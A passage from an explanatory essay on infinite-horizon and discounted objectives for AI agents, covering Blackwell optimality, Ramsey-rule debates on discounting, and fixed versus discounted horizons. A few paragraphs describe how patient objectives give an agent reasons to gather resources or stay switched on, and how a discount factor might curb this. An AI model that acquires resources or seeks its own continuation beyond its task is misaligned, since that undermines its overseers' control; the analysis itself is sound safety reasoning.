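| Overtaking | $u$ if $c \le 0$, $v$ if $c \ge 2$, no verdict in between |
| Average overtaking | $u$ if $c < 1$, level at $c = 1$, $v$ if $c > 1$ |
| 1-optimality | $u$ if $c < 1$, level at $c = 1$, $v$ if $c > 1$ |
| Blackwell optimality | $u$ if $c \le 1$, $v$ if $c > 1$ |

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a *Blackwell discount factor*, a threshold above which any policy that is optimal for the discounted sum is also Blackwell optimal. An engineer who knows the threshold can therefore find a Blackwell optimal policy with ordinary discounting. But the threshold depends on the rewards, and no fixed discount factor is close enough to 1 for every problem. If $c$ is 1.01, for example, discounted agents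 switch from $u$ to $v$ at a γ of about 0.98, and if $c$ is 1.001, they switch at about 0.998.

### Why stationary policies give comparable streams

Jonsson starts from five axioms, including Pareto and anonymity. A third requires that $u$ be at least as good as $v$ if, for every large enough $n$, $u$ beats $v$ when all rewards after step $n$ in both streams are replaced with zeros. The last two require that the ranking of two streams stay the same when the same reward is put in front of both, or when the same third stream is added to both.

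Jonsson's main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and agents that choose among stationary policies. Any policy that is optimal under a rule satisfying the five axioms is also optimal under average overtaking. Overtaking satisfies the axioms too, but it can leave an agent without an optimal policy, as the example shows. If a rule satisfies the axioms, is continuous, and ranks every pair of streams from stationary policies, it must agree with average overtaking on all those streams. For continuity, Jonsson can measure how close two streams are by adding up the gaps between them, as Svensson did to avoid Diamond's impossibility.

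The proof works because a stationary policy in a finite problem applies the same transition probabilities at every step, so its expected rewards converge exponentially fast to a repeating cycle. If two such reward streams have different long-run averages, the gap between their running totals, $D_n$, eventually grows without limit, and the stream with the higher average ranks higher. If the averages are equal, the gains and losses cancel over a common cycle, so $D_n$ also converges to a repeating cycle. $D_n$ therefore has a long-run average, and the sign of that average determines the ranking.

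The comparison therefore uses two numbers, and the second only breaks ties in the first. This is consistent with Basu and Mitra's theorem, which rules out a single score on all streams and whose proof needs uncountably many streams. An agent with ten states and three actions in each has only $3^{10}$, or 59,049, stationary policies that don't randomize.

Jonsson and Voorneveld reach the same rule from a shorter list: Pareto, the axiom about adding a third stream, and a *compensation principle*. Under this principle, delaying a stream by one step makes it neither better nor worse if the new first step yields the stream's long-run average. In the example, suppose that a first step of $c$ exactly compensates for delaying $u$. Delaying it again with another $c$ should also be neutral, so $(c, c, 2, 0, 2, 0, \dots)$ is as good as $(2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, \dots)$. These streams differ only in their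 first two steps, which total $2c$ in one and 2 in the other, so $c$ must be 1, the average of $u$.

The principle has a drawback when rewards become rarer and rarer. For example, a stream might give a reward of 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 at every other step. Its long-run average is zero, so the principle treats delaying it without compensation as neutral. Yet the original's running total is never behind the delayed version's and is ahead infinitely often. Overtaking ranks the original higher, which seems more natural.

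### Keeping the average and weakening Pareto

Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, derives ranking by the long-run average (the *Cesàro average*) from five axioms, for all bounded streams that have such an average. Two of the axioms are anonymity and continuity. The third is a weak form of Pareto, under which a stream must rank higher if it is better at every step by at least some fixed amount. Under the fourth, adding the same reward to one step of both streams must not change their ranking. The fifth, *mean consistency*, involves replacing every reward after step $n$ in each stream with that stream's average up to step $n$. If the first modified stream ranks at least as high as the second for every sufficiently large $n$, the first original stream must also rank at least as high as the second.

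Jonsson and Voorneveld keep the Pareto principle and accept that their rule leaves some streams unranked, while Nakamura weakens the principle to keep a complete and continuous ranking. The two rules come from nearly the same formula, since multiplying the discounted sum by $1 - \gamma$ before letting $\gamma$ approach 1 gives the long-run average. In the example, $2/(1+\gamma) - c$ multiplied by $1 - \gamma$ goes to zero in the limit whatever $c$ is, so $c$ drops out. Weakening the Pareto principle seems unnecessary for an agent with stationary policies in a finite world, because average overtaking already ranks all its streams.

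Nakamura's axioms can also extend to bounded streams without a long-run average, but there several rankings satisfy them instead of one, so a designer would have to choose among these on other grounds.

### Policies that depend on the clock

Restricting an agent to stationary policies can greatly limit the reward streams it can produce. Xu (2026), in *When Can an Infinite-Stream Evaluation Support Dynamic Programming?*, describes a machine with one state and two actions, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. A stationary policy gives the same expected reward at every step. But policies that can randomize and change with the step number can produce every stream of expected rewards between 0 and 1. Even without randomizing, they can produce every stream of zeros and ones, which is enough for the impossibility proofs of Basu and Mitra and of Lauwers. So without the restriction, the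 claim that agents produce only orderly streams fails even for a very simple machine.

However, an agent doesn't have to rank all its options to pick the best. On Xu's machine, Pareto alone is enough to show that it should always take the action with reward 1. Similarly, every problem with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. For every γ above the threshold, its discounted sum is at least as high as that of any other policy, including policies whose actions depend on the time, so no other policy can do better as γ approaches 1. The agent can choose this policy even if it can't compare two inferior ones.

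Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, test how far this depends on the way the objective weighs time. They start from Neyman's 2023 theorem that a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for all *patient valuations* at once. A patient valuation gives no weight to any single step and assigns each stream a value between the lower and upper limits of its running average.

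Flesch and colleagues then construct a weighting outside this class for which a problem with three states has no optimal policy. Numbering the steps from 1, the agent chooses at every odd step between a reward now and a reward at the next step. Half of the objective's weight is spread evenly over the odd steps. The other half lies on the even steps, arranged so that the multiples of $2^n$ carry all of it, however large $n$ is. The agent can collect this second half by giving up the odd reward just before each multiple of $2^n$, for a total score of $1 - 1/2^n$. With a larger $n$, the agent gives up fewer odd rewards and scores higher. But an agent that never gives one up scores only 1/2, and no policy scores 1. The weighting is artificial, and the proof that it exists doesn't supply a formula that anyone could program.

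A rule can also fail in practice if it doesn't work with *dynamic programming*, which engineers usually use to compute good policies. This method works out the value of a choice from its immediate reward and the value of what follows. Xu shows that some ways of assigning finite values to infinite sums don't permit this. Under *Ramanujan summation*, for example, a stream of zeros has a value but a 1 followed by zeros has none, so the algorithm cannot compare actions that lead to these two streams. The limit of discounted sums avoids this problem because whenever it gives a stream a finite value, it also gives one to the same stream with another reward in front.

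### When waiting always looks better

Infinitely many states cause more trouble. Suppose an agent can stop at any step $n$ from 1 onwards and receive a single reward of $1 - 1/n$. The state has to include the number of steps waited, so there are infinitely many states. Stopping at step 10 gives a reward of 0.9, and stopping at step 1,000 gives 0.999. Waiting one more step always increases the reward for stopping, so an agent that waits whenever waiting is better never stops and receives nothing.

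No optimal policy exists here under overtaking, average overtaking or 1-optimality, because for every stopping time there is a better one. The long-run average doesn't help either, because it gives every policy the same value, including never stopping. This example appears under the motto "Immortal agents are lazy" in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter.

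A discounted agent does stop, because waiting from step $n$ to step $n+1$ raises its score only if $\gamma > 1 - 1/n^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, steps 10 and 11 tie for best, and with $\gamma = 0.9999$, steps 100 and 101 do. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best stopping time keeps getting later, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

An agent with a finite horizon $T$ stops at $T$ and earns $1 - 1/T$, which is nearly the best possible. But the longer the horizon, the longer the agent waits, and the limiting plan is to wait forever. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes another problem, in which an agent with a finite lifetime does best to output 0 for $s$ steps and then 1 for the remaining $s^2$ steps. If its lifetime is infinite, it puts off the switch forever and earns nothing. Hutter considers setting the lifetime to an enormous but simply defined number, such as $2^{2^{16}}$,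 and is unsure whether the exact choice would matter much.

The limit of finite plans is often a good plan for an infinite horizon. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (Cai and Nitta, 2008) studies an economy that divides each period's output between consumption and investment. When output is capital to the power 0.3 and there is no discounting, the planner invests nothing in the last period, 23% of output one period earlier, 28% two periods earlier and 29.4% three periods earlier. With no final period, the share is 30%. The horizon affects investment only near the end, and the limiting plan is optimal.

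Cai and Nitta's general condition is that the loss from following the limiting plan becomes negligible compared with the total value at stake. Their test lets every plan use up its remaining stock on the final date, as if the planner knew that date in advance. This suits an economy, but it would also make endless waiting rank very highly, because the test would assume the agent could always collect the gains at the last moment.

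*Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) discusses a version of the puzzle in which the reward for stopping grows without limit. An agent willing to settle for a good enough reward can still wait forever if it judges one step at a time, because waiting one more step is always good enough too. The entry suggests choosing a whole strategy at the start, which makes "stop at step 1,000" acceptable but rules out "never stop". In the version where the reward for stopping at step $n$ is $1 - 1/n$, this strategy gives up at most 0.001, but the agent has to stick to it even though waiting one more step at step 1,000 would bring a larger reward.

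### Uncertainty about the model

So far the agent has known all the probabilities and rewards. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, study an agent that has to learn them. The probability that their algorithms make an error shrinks towards zero. But an algorithm can stop after finitely many steps and return its answer only if the problem has a unique *Bellman-optimal* policy, meaning one whose every action is best given its later consequences. Jonsson's example shows why ties are a problem. If $c$ is exactly 1, the Blackwell-optimal choice is $u$. But an agent with only noisy measurements of $c$ can never rule out that the true value is 1.0001, in which case it should choose $v$. Choosing wrongly would lose little reward in this example, so an agent that cares about the size of its errors can tolerate the mistake.

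*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* names two further gaps. The model assumes that the reward for each state never changes, but people revise their views about what is valuable. Also, even if the best current theory implies a finite model, that theory could be wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent that takes this possibility into account.

Ord points out that even if an agent is certain that its world will end, uncertainty about the risk of ending can make its expected total reward infinite. Suppose the world has the same probability of ending at every step, and the agent considers every value of that probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that the world survives $t$ steps is then $1/(t+1)$. A reward of 1 per step has expected values of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity.

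### Acting on a finite part of an infinite world

A total can also be infinite for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. If the universe contains infinitely many people, the sum of value may be the same infinity whatever anyone does, so saving a life would seem to improve nothing. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) reply that one should compare two outcomes by adding up the differences between them at each location, which might be a person or a point in space and time. They call this principle *Sum of Differences*. For example, the outcomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … are identical from the fourth location on. Subtracting the second from the first gives −1, 1 and 1 at the first three locations, so the first outcome is better by 1.

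A second principle does the same for probabilities. For each location and each value it might have, one multiplies the value by the change in that value's probability, then adds up the results. A location drops out of the sum if the choice doesn't change these probabilities, even if it changes what actually happens there. Some versions of current cosmology imply that random fluctuations will keep producing minds forever after the universe has run down. A small act today might affect which minds appear, but nobody can predict how, so the probabilities are the same for every option. Apart from such effects, the running down of the universe and the speed of light confine an agent's influence to a finite region, and Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that the agent can often reason as if only that region existed.

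They name several exceptions. A future civilization might create new universes or perform infinitely many computations in a finite time, so any act that makes its survival more likely would change the prospects of infinitely many locations. Another exception arises under some non-causal decision theories, where an agent's choice counts as evidence about what its near-duplicates elsewhere will choose. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many of these near-duplicates.

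Some infinite effects are easy to rank. Raising the chance that an infinite happy population will exist from 50% to 51% is an improvement. It outweighs any finite loss, so an agent that reasons this way would give up any finite benefit for a slightly better chance of an infinite one. Other effects can't be ranked without a natural order in which to add the values. Suppose an act makes a future with values 2, 6, 2, 6, … more likely and one with values 3, 4, 3, 4, … less likely. The differences are −1, 2, −1, 2, …, and their sum depends on the order in which they are added. If the locations are successive time steps, they have a natural order, and overtaking ranks the first future higher. People scattered through space have no such order. Tarsney and Wilkinson think cases like this may be common among choices that affect the very long run.

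### From impossibility to a finite horizon

In a world with finitely many states and actions, the theorems on infinite streams give a designer no reason to choose a finite horizon. The agent has a stationary policy that no other policy beats under a rule that satisfies both Pareto and anonymity. Cutting the objective off at $T$ would violate both conditions.

The case for a cut-off is stronger where the patient rules fail, as in the waiting problem or when tiny chances of infinite effects would outweigh everything else. A finite horizon with bounded rewards prevents both failures, but discounting does too. A horizon of $T = 1{,}000$ makes the waiting agent stop at step 1,000, and so does a discount factor just below 0.999999. In either case the designer has picked a number that doesn't follow from the problem.

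The patient rules also give an agent more reason to gather resources, which some designers will not want. If nobody ever switches off the depot from the earlier example, every rule in the table has the agent expand it, because doubling the reward forever makes up for ten steps without any. The agent would still expand the depot if doing so took a million steps. A designer may want a shorter horizon for this reason, even though the patient rules can rank the agent's options.

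## Whether later benefits should count for less

Average overtaking and the other patient rules give a benefit 500 years away as much weight as the same benefit tomorrow. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the later benefit would count for only about 1/150 as much, so a policy would have to save some 150 lives in the 2520s to match one life saved now. Philosophers and economists have argued for more than a century about whether any such rate is defensible. The question is difficult partly because a single rate often combines several different reasons for discounting.

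### What goes into a discount rate

Economists usually separate the reasons with the *Ramsey rule*, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves, 2017), a survey of the debate, gives it as

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

The rate $r$ applies to *consumption*, the goods and services people use. The rate of *pure time preference*, $\delta$, applies to well-being itself, and is above zero if well-being counts for less merely because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at the rate $g$, and $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra pound becomes less useful as people get richer.

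The rule comes from multiplying two weights. If consumption grows by a factor of $e^{gt}$ over $t$ years, under the utility function that economists usually assume, an extra pound at the end of that time adds $e^{-\eta g t}$ times as much well-being as an extra pound today. Pure time preference multiplies that well-being by $e^{-\delta t}$. The product is $e^{-(\delta + \eta g)t}$, which is the discount factor for the rate $r$.

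With $\eta = 1$ and growth of 1.3% a year, people a century from now will be about 3.7 times as rich, and an extra pound will do them 1/3.7 as much good as it does people today. This is a reason to discount pounds, but not to discount a cured headache or a saved life. If people are going to be poorer, later pounds count for more.

The economist Nicholas Stern used these values in his 2007 review of climate change and added 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity dies out for an unrelated reason. His total discount rate was 1.4%, while many of his critics used 4 to 6%. A benefit a century away is worth about 54 times as much at a rate of 2% as at 6%. Greaves attributes Stern's dispute with the economist William Nordhaus over how much to do about climate change almost entirely to their different discount rates.

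Stern's 0.1% takes the place of $\delta$ in the formula, but it represents the risk of human extinction rather than pure time preference. A benefit planned for 2526 never happens if nobody is alive then. Even if people are alive, they may get nothing from the plan, because its effects are hard to predict. In *An attack on the social discount rate*, the philosopher Derek Parfit objected to using a time discount for this uncertainty, because the discount should follow the probability. A prediction that a waste container will corrode within 300 years may be more reliable than one about next year's fashions. An agent that forecasts outcomes already accounts for these probabilities, so a discount factor that also covered them would count them twice.

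Another common reason to count later benefits for less is that money received early can be invested to earn more. Parfit replied that people consume many benefits rather than invest them. If a new airport destroys beautiful countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it every year afterward, and they could not have invested one year's enjoyment to get more of it later.

### Whether the date matters in itself

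The moral dispute is about $\delta$ with these other reasons removed. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. He made an exception only for uncertainty about an action's effects and about whether anyone will exist to feel them. Ramsey built his theory on this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019). In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Parfit (1981) called a difference in timing "in itself morally neutral".

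Greaves describes an argument that doesn't rest on this intuition alone. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. With $\delta$ at 1% a year, a delay of a century cuts the weight of her life by almost two thirds, so the discounted sum is higher if she lives the earlier, worse life. The discounted sum therefore violates the Pareto condition applied to people, although it satisfies the condition when one compares streams step by step.

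Discounting also has odd implications for the past. If the weights keep rising as one goes back in time, a death in 1526 was about 150 times as bad as a death today. Discounting only the future avoids this, but then the weights change as time passes. The philosopher John Broome has pressed this problem in several works, and Greaves illustrates it with a man called Ben, who discounts the future by 60% a day and gives the past and present equal weight. On Monday, Ben chooses one doughnut on Tuesday, worth 0.4 to him, over two on Wednesday, worth 0.32 in total. By Wednesday he gives both days the same weight and wishes he had chosen the two doughnuts, as he could have predicted on Monday.

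Greaves considers foreseeable regret less serious than making a plan that one expects to reverse. Ben discounts at a constant rate, which keeps the relative weight of two future days the same as they approach, so he never wants to reverse his choice while he still can. Ramsey insisted on a constant rate for a similar reason. If people discounted more heavily for the first fifty years, those alive in 1928 would compare 2000 with 2050 at the lower rate, while those alive in 2000 would use the higher one. Ben's kind of regret makes no difference to what an AI agent does if the agent only ranks possible futures, so Broome's objection matters more to a theory of what is good than to the design of an agent.

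### Impatience from axioms

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the best-known formal argument on the other side in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). He showed that a score for infinite consumption programmes must be impatient, at least for broad classes of programmes, if it satisfies five conditions that don't mention impatience. The score must be continuous, respond to changes in consumption, and have a best and a worst programme. What happens in one period must not affect how the score ranks what happens in the others. The fifth condition, stationarity, is that if two programmes have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier must leave their ranking unchanged (HET Website, *The Koopmans Axiomatization*).

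A simple case shows where the impatience comes from. Suppose the score of a programme is the utility of its first period plus β times the score of the rest. A programme that yields 1 in every period then has a score $V$ with

$$V = 1 + \beta V$$

If β is 1, no finite number solves this equation. If β is above 1, the solution is $1/(1-\beta)$, which is negative, so an endless run of ones would score below an endless run of zeros. The score is sensible only if β is below 1, which makes β a discount factor. Koopmans's result does not depend on this additive formula.

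The theorem gives little support to the discount rates that people use. Greaves reports the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small positive rate is enough to satisfy such theorems. A rate of $10^{-100}$% a year would do. One can also reject the theorem's conditions, as Svensson did by questioning continuity. Average overtaking also avoids the conclusion, because it compares programmes without giving each a score. An engineer who needs a single score can cite Koopmans as a reason to keep γ below 1, but not as a reason to prefer 0.99 to 0.9999999.

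### How much zero discounting demands

Ramsey calculated that a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300 of it, and admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a formula for the best share of output to save in a very simple economy, where investment earns a constant return $\mu$:

$$s = \frac{\mu - \delta}{\eta \mu}$$

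At a return of 5%, Stern's values imply saving 98% of output, however poor the society is. The values Nordhaus used in 1994 ($\delta$ = 3%, $\eta$ = 1) imply saving 40%. Greaves points out that the people who benefit from this saving would be richer than those who make the sacrifice, so the demand is harder to accept than a demand to help the poor.

Defenders of a zero rate can answer by raising $\eta$, which gives more weight to the poorer, earlier generations. With $\delta$ at zero, the best share to save is $1/\eta$, so $\eta = 3$ brings it down to a third. Greaves cites a study of insurance choices that put $\eta$ between 2 and 4, so a value of 3 has some independent support. Technical progress can also reduce the need for heavy saving. The extreme figures therefore count against combining a rate near zero with a low $\eta$, but they don't show which of the two is wrong.

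Another reply is that later well-being can be just as valuable as earlier well-being without anyone having a duty to produce as much value as possible. This works for people, who can recognize that an outcome would be better and still decline to sacrifice everything for it. It helps less when designing an agent that maximizes a score, because the agent will make the sacrifice unless its designer changes the score or limits what the agent may do.

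### Special ties to the near future

Most people think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers extending this idea to later generations. On this view, we can justifiably show extra concern for the next generation because they are our children, but less for our grandchildren's generation, and less again as the family connection weakens. He calls this "discounting for kinship".

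Parfit had objected that such ties cannot justify a constant rate. They add extra weight to the concern we owe everyone, and only that extra weight fades, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this and applies it to a discount rate of 1.5% a year, which over 500 years gives one person now the same weight as 1,710 people then. That would be acceptable only to someone who would also put one of their own ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty.

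The discount rate therefore has to fall over time, which brings back Broome's worry about inconsistency. Mogensen replies that a society in 2500 will consist of different people with different loyalties, so nobody will have changed their mind. He also considers the objection that many people in rich countries are no more closely related to the people now living in poor countries than to those who will live there in the future. He suggests that when the whole world makes a decision together, the relevant group is everyone now alive, and the next generation are that group's children. An AI agent has no children, so it could use this argument only on behalf of the people it works for.

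Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that nearness in time by itself strengthens some duties. In his main example, someone in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people he asked would save the 5,000. A constant discount rate of just 0.26% a year would be enough to justify that choice.

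Lloyd also reexamines a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick that critics of discounting often cite. In it, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Lloyd argues that the first answer is most naturally read as a judgement about how bad the two deaths are, not about what we should do. He treats the second as limited evidence that many respondents supported some form of discounting. Frederick himself warned that respondents may have doubted whether the distant lives would really be saved, in which case their answers would partly reflect that doubt.

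Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also argue that concern for future well-being should decline with time, partly because of special duties. But Lloyd agrees with Mogensen that the decline can't go on at a constant rate, and says that the weight must level off above zero. The weight $\gamma^t$ in an ordinary discounted objective falls toward zero at a constant rate, so even if these defences of discounting succeed, they don't support the formula that engineers normally use.

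### When the end date is unknown

The chance that the future never arrives does support that formula, as long as the chance is constant. The office robot that might break down after any step was one example, and the same holds for an agent whose whole world may end. If the probability of ending after each step is $1-\gamma$, step $T$ is the last with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$. An agent that gives equal weight to every step until the end then has an expected total of

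$$\sum_{T=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^T \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r_t \sum_{T=t}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^T \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

In the middle expression, the reward $r_t$ counts for every end date from $t$ onwards, and the probabilities of these dates add up to $\gamma^t$. A finite horizon of unknown length therefore gives every stream the same score as an infinite horizon with a discount.

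The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Ramsey's choice of an endless future on the grounds that the end date is unknown. A planner who stops at year $T$ must decide how much to leave behind in case the world continues. That requires valuing the years after $T$, so the planner's actual horizon extends beyond $T$.

If the world has a constant 1% chance of ending each year, an agent should plan with an infinite horizon. It expects 100 more years at the start, and still expects 100 more if the world has survived for 500, so it never reaches a known last year in which it could stop maintaining what it owns. But at the start, the years after the first 500 carry less than 1% of the total weight in its plan, so the far future matters much less than the word "infinite" suggests. If there is a latest possible end date, the agent has a final year to plan for. For example, a shop whose lease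 may end early but cannot run beyond three years has a finite horizon.

If the agent isn't sure what the chance of ending is, the far future can count for much more, as in Ord's example where the expected total is infinite. How much the far future counts therefore depends on how quickly the probability of survival falls, which an unknown end date alone doesn't determine.

The derivation also assumes that the agent cannot change this probability. An agent that gives all steps equal weight scores higher if it lowers the chance of ending. An agent whose designer wrote γ into the objective as a weight cannot raise its score by making γ larger. The two agents rank fixed streams identically but may behave differently when they can make an ending less likely.

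In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) apply the same mathematics to human extinction. A selfish person discounts later benefits equally for the risk of their own death and the risk that everyone dies. Someone who cares as much about their descendants discounts only for extinction, provided births replace deaths, because the descendants will enjoy what the person doesn't live to see. Similarly, an AI agent that its developer may replace with a newer model has reason to discount for replacement only if its objective excludes what the successor achieves.

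Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe the risk of extinction is higher will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, which is a large exception because lowering the risk is the purpose of prevention.

The paradox applies to slow projects, where greater risk weakens the case for acting, but not to measures that work at once. In a society with one unit of well-being per year and a constant annual extinction risk $M$, removing the risk for the coming year adds exactly one unit to the expected total, whatever $M$ is. A higher $M$ means more risk to remove but fewer expected years to save, and the two effects cancel. If the measure takes 50 years to prepare and then removes one year's risk, it adds $(1-M)^{50}$ units, which is 0.61 at an annual risk of 1% and 0.08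 at 5%.

### Whose rate an agent should use

An agent that helps someone with their own savings could reasonably adopt that person's impatience. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) compares this impatience to caring about a basketball team, which may be groundless but is still a preference that counts. However, *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed, 2018) argues that the best justification for discounting one's own future is that less of one's present self will be around to enjoy it, and that this supports only a form of discounting that others could exploit. The argument from preference also covers only the user's own life. An agent deciding how to dispose of a factory's waste could not use it to discount harm to the people who will live nearby in 2100, because they have not agreed to this.

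For decisions like that, the agent could use society's discount rate, but people disagree about who belongs to the society. The economist Stephen Marglin thought that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. The earlier economist Arthur Pigou called the government a trustee for unborn generations as well as present ones. Ramsey may have had one rate for private life and another for public policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) relays this suggestion as an explanation for why Ramsey was less strict about discounting in an after-dinner talk than in his 1928 paper.

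An agent that is unsure which discount rate is right could average the discount factors, as the economist Martin Weitzman proposed. If rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely, the average factor corresponds to 2.8% a year over ten years but only 1.1% over 500, because by then the 5% rate contributes almost nothing to the average. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like this is correct, though economists still disagree about why. British government guidance from 2003 also used lower rates for more distant effects, with 2% for those 126 to 200 years away and less for anything later.

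A developer might also choose a discount rate to make the agent safer. If a low $\gamma$ leaves the agent with little to gain from building up resources for years, or from staying switched on, the developer may want a low $\gamma$ whatever the moral value of the future is. Rates chosen for this reason can be far higher than any defended in the moral debate over $\delta$. For example, discounting by 1% an hour leaves a benefit one week away with less than a fifth of its weight.

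The arguments about pure time preference neither justify such a rate nor rule it out, because they are about how much later well-being matters, and the developer's reason is about how the agent will behave. Similarly, a company can bar a new clerk from spending more than £500 without believing that larger purchases are worthless. Someone who gives all generations equal weight could choose a very impatient agent because a patient one might endanger those generations. Someone who discounts at 3% a year would have no reason to choose such an agent if it turned out to be no safer. The choice depends on whether impatience makes agents safer and on its drawbacks, including the harm the agent may cause by ignoring later effects.

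That drawback is especially serious when the agent gives advice on long-run policy. Suppose a government could spend 1 unit today to prevent 100 units of harm in 500 years. With Stern's 0.1% a year for extinction risk, preventing the harm is worth about 61 units today, so the project is worthwhile. At 1% a year, it is worth about 0.7 units and the project fails. At 1% an hour, the harm would count for almost nothing even if it came next year. An adviser that scored policies with its own safety discount would recommend against almost every long-term project, and its clients might mistake a setting chosen to control the adviser for a finding about the policy.

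A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the agent's own discount rate separate from the rate used to compare policies. The agent's objective might reward only an accurate report, finished today, while the client chooses the rate for comparing policies or asks for results at several rates. The report should also show the effects year by year. *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* (Tarsney, 2017) argues that any single discount rate is a misleading way to assess climate policy, given the long periods and unusual uncertainties. Keeping the rates separate is harder if the agent's reward depends on how the policy turns out, because its own discount rate then affects which policies are worth recommending. This approach also requires someone to check the report's accuracy today, although many of its predictions are about events centuries away.

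## Fixed, rolling and discounted horizons in an agent's objective

A developer choosing a horizon for its effect on behaviour has three main options. A *fixed horizon* ends at a set date, which comes nearer as the agent works. A *rolling horizon* is a window of constant length that moves forward with the agent. A *discounted objective* has no end date but gives less weight to later steps.

The example of a simple machine shows how differently agents behave under fixed, rolling and discounted horizons. At every step, the machine earns a reward and the agent can spend 3 units on upkeep. Each time the agent skips upkeep, the machine earns 1 unit less at every later step.

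### Working back from a fixed end

An agent with a fixed horizon can find its best plan by *backward induction*, a form of dynamic programming that starts at the last step and works towards the present. At step $T$ only the immediate reward matters. At each earlier step, the agent adds the value of the state that follows, which it has already worked out. Write $V_t(s)$ for the most the agent can still expect to earn from state $s$ at step $t$. The rule is

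$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big] \Big), \qquad V_{T+1}(s) = 0$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possibilities.

At step $T$, upkeep on the machine costs 3 units and protects nothing that counts. Upkeep protects 1 unit at step $T-1$, 2 units at $T-2$, and 3 units at $T-3$, where the benefit equals the cost. It is worthwhile at every earlier step, so the agent maintains the machine until near the end and neglects it for the last three steps.

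To act this way, the agent has to know how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a task with several goals and a time limit. An agent that couldn't see the remaining time always headed for the closest goal, even when it was too late to get there. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to stay where it was when there wasn't enough time to reach the closest goal.

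A longer horizon makes end effects a smaller part of the whole, but it doesn't remove them. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) surveys a pattern that economists named after toll roads, because a short detour to reach a fast road saves time on a long trip. In many problems, the best plan moves to the best steady state, stays there most of the time and may leave it towards the end. The time it spends elsewhere stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the horizon.

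One example is a fishery where the highest sustainable fish density is 5 and the best steady density is 2.75. If the density starts at 0.5, the plan allows no fishing until it reaches 2.75, and then just enough to hold it there. Near the end, fishing switches to the maximum rate. Solving the equations shows that the density falls to about 1.7 by the end, a drop of almost 40%. The drop is the same whether the horizon is 2 time units or 200.

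Giving no weight to steps after $T$ does more damage when a large loss falls just after $T$. Suppose the agent can accept a loss of 5 now to prevent a loss of 50 at step $T+1$. Preventing the later loss lowers its score by 5 and doing nothing leaves the score unchanged, so the agent does nothing, however large the later loss is.

### Putting a price on what is left

A terminal value can correct both faults. If it subtracts 50 for leaving the danger in place, then removing the danger, which subtracts 5, gives a score 45 higher than leaving it. In the fishery, one more unit of density is worth about 1.27 to the planner in the steady state, and crediting that amount for each unit left at the end is enough to stop the final run-down.

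The right credit for the machine depends on what happens to it after the final step. If someone will use it for another 100 steps, the credit should be 100 for each unit of output it can still produce per step, and the agent then keeps up maintenance to the end. If the owner plans to scrap it, the credit should be zero. To compute exact terminal values in general, the designer has to find the best continuation from every possible final state, which the cut-off was supposed to avoid.

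In practice, the terminal value has to be estimated. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* also describes an agent, in the task with several goals, whose training added an estimate of the state's value whenever time ran out. This agent learned to go for the most rewarding goal. But any error in the estimate becomes part of the objective. If the terminal value includes the machine's condition but leaves out the waste in the yard, the agent has a reason to spend its last steps polishing the machine and piling up waste.

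### A window that moves

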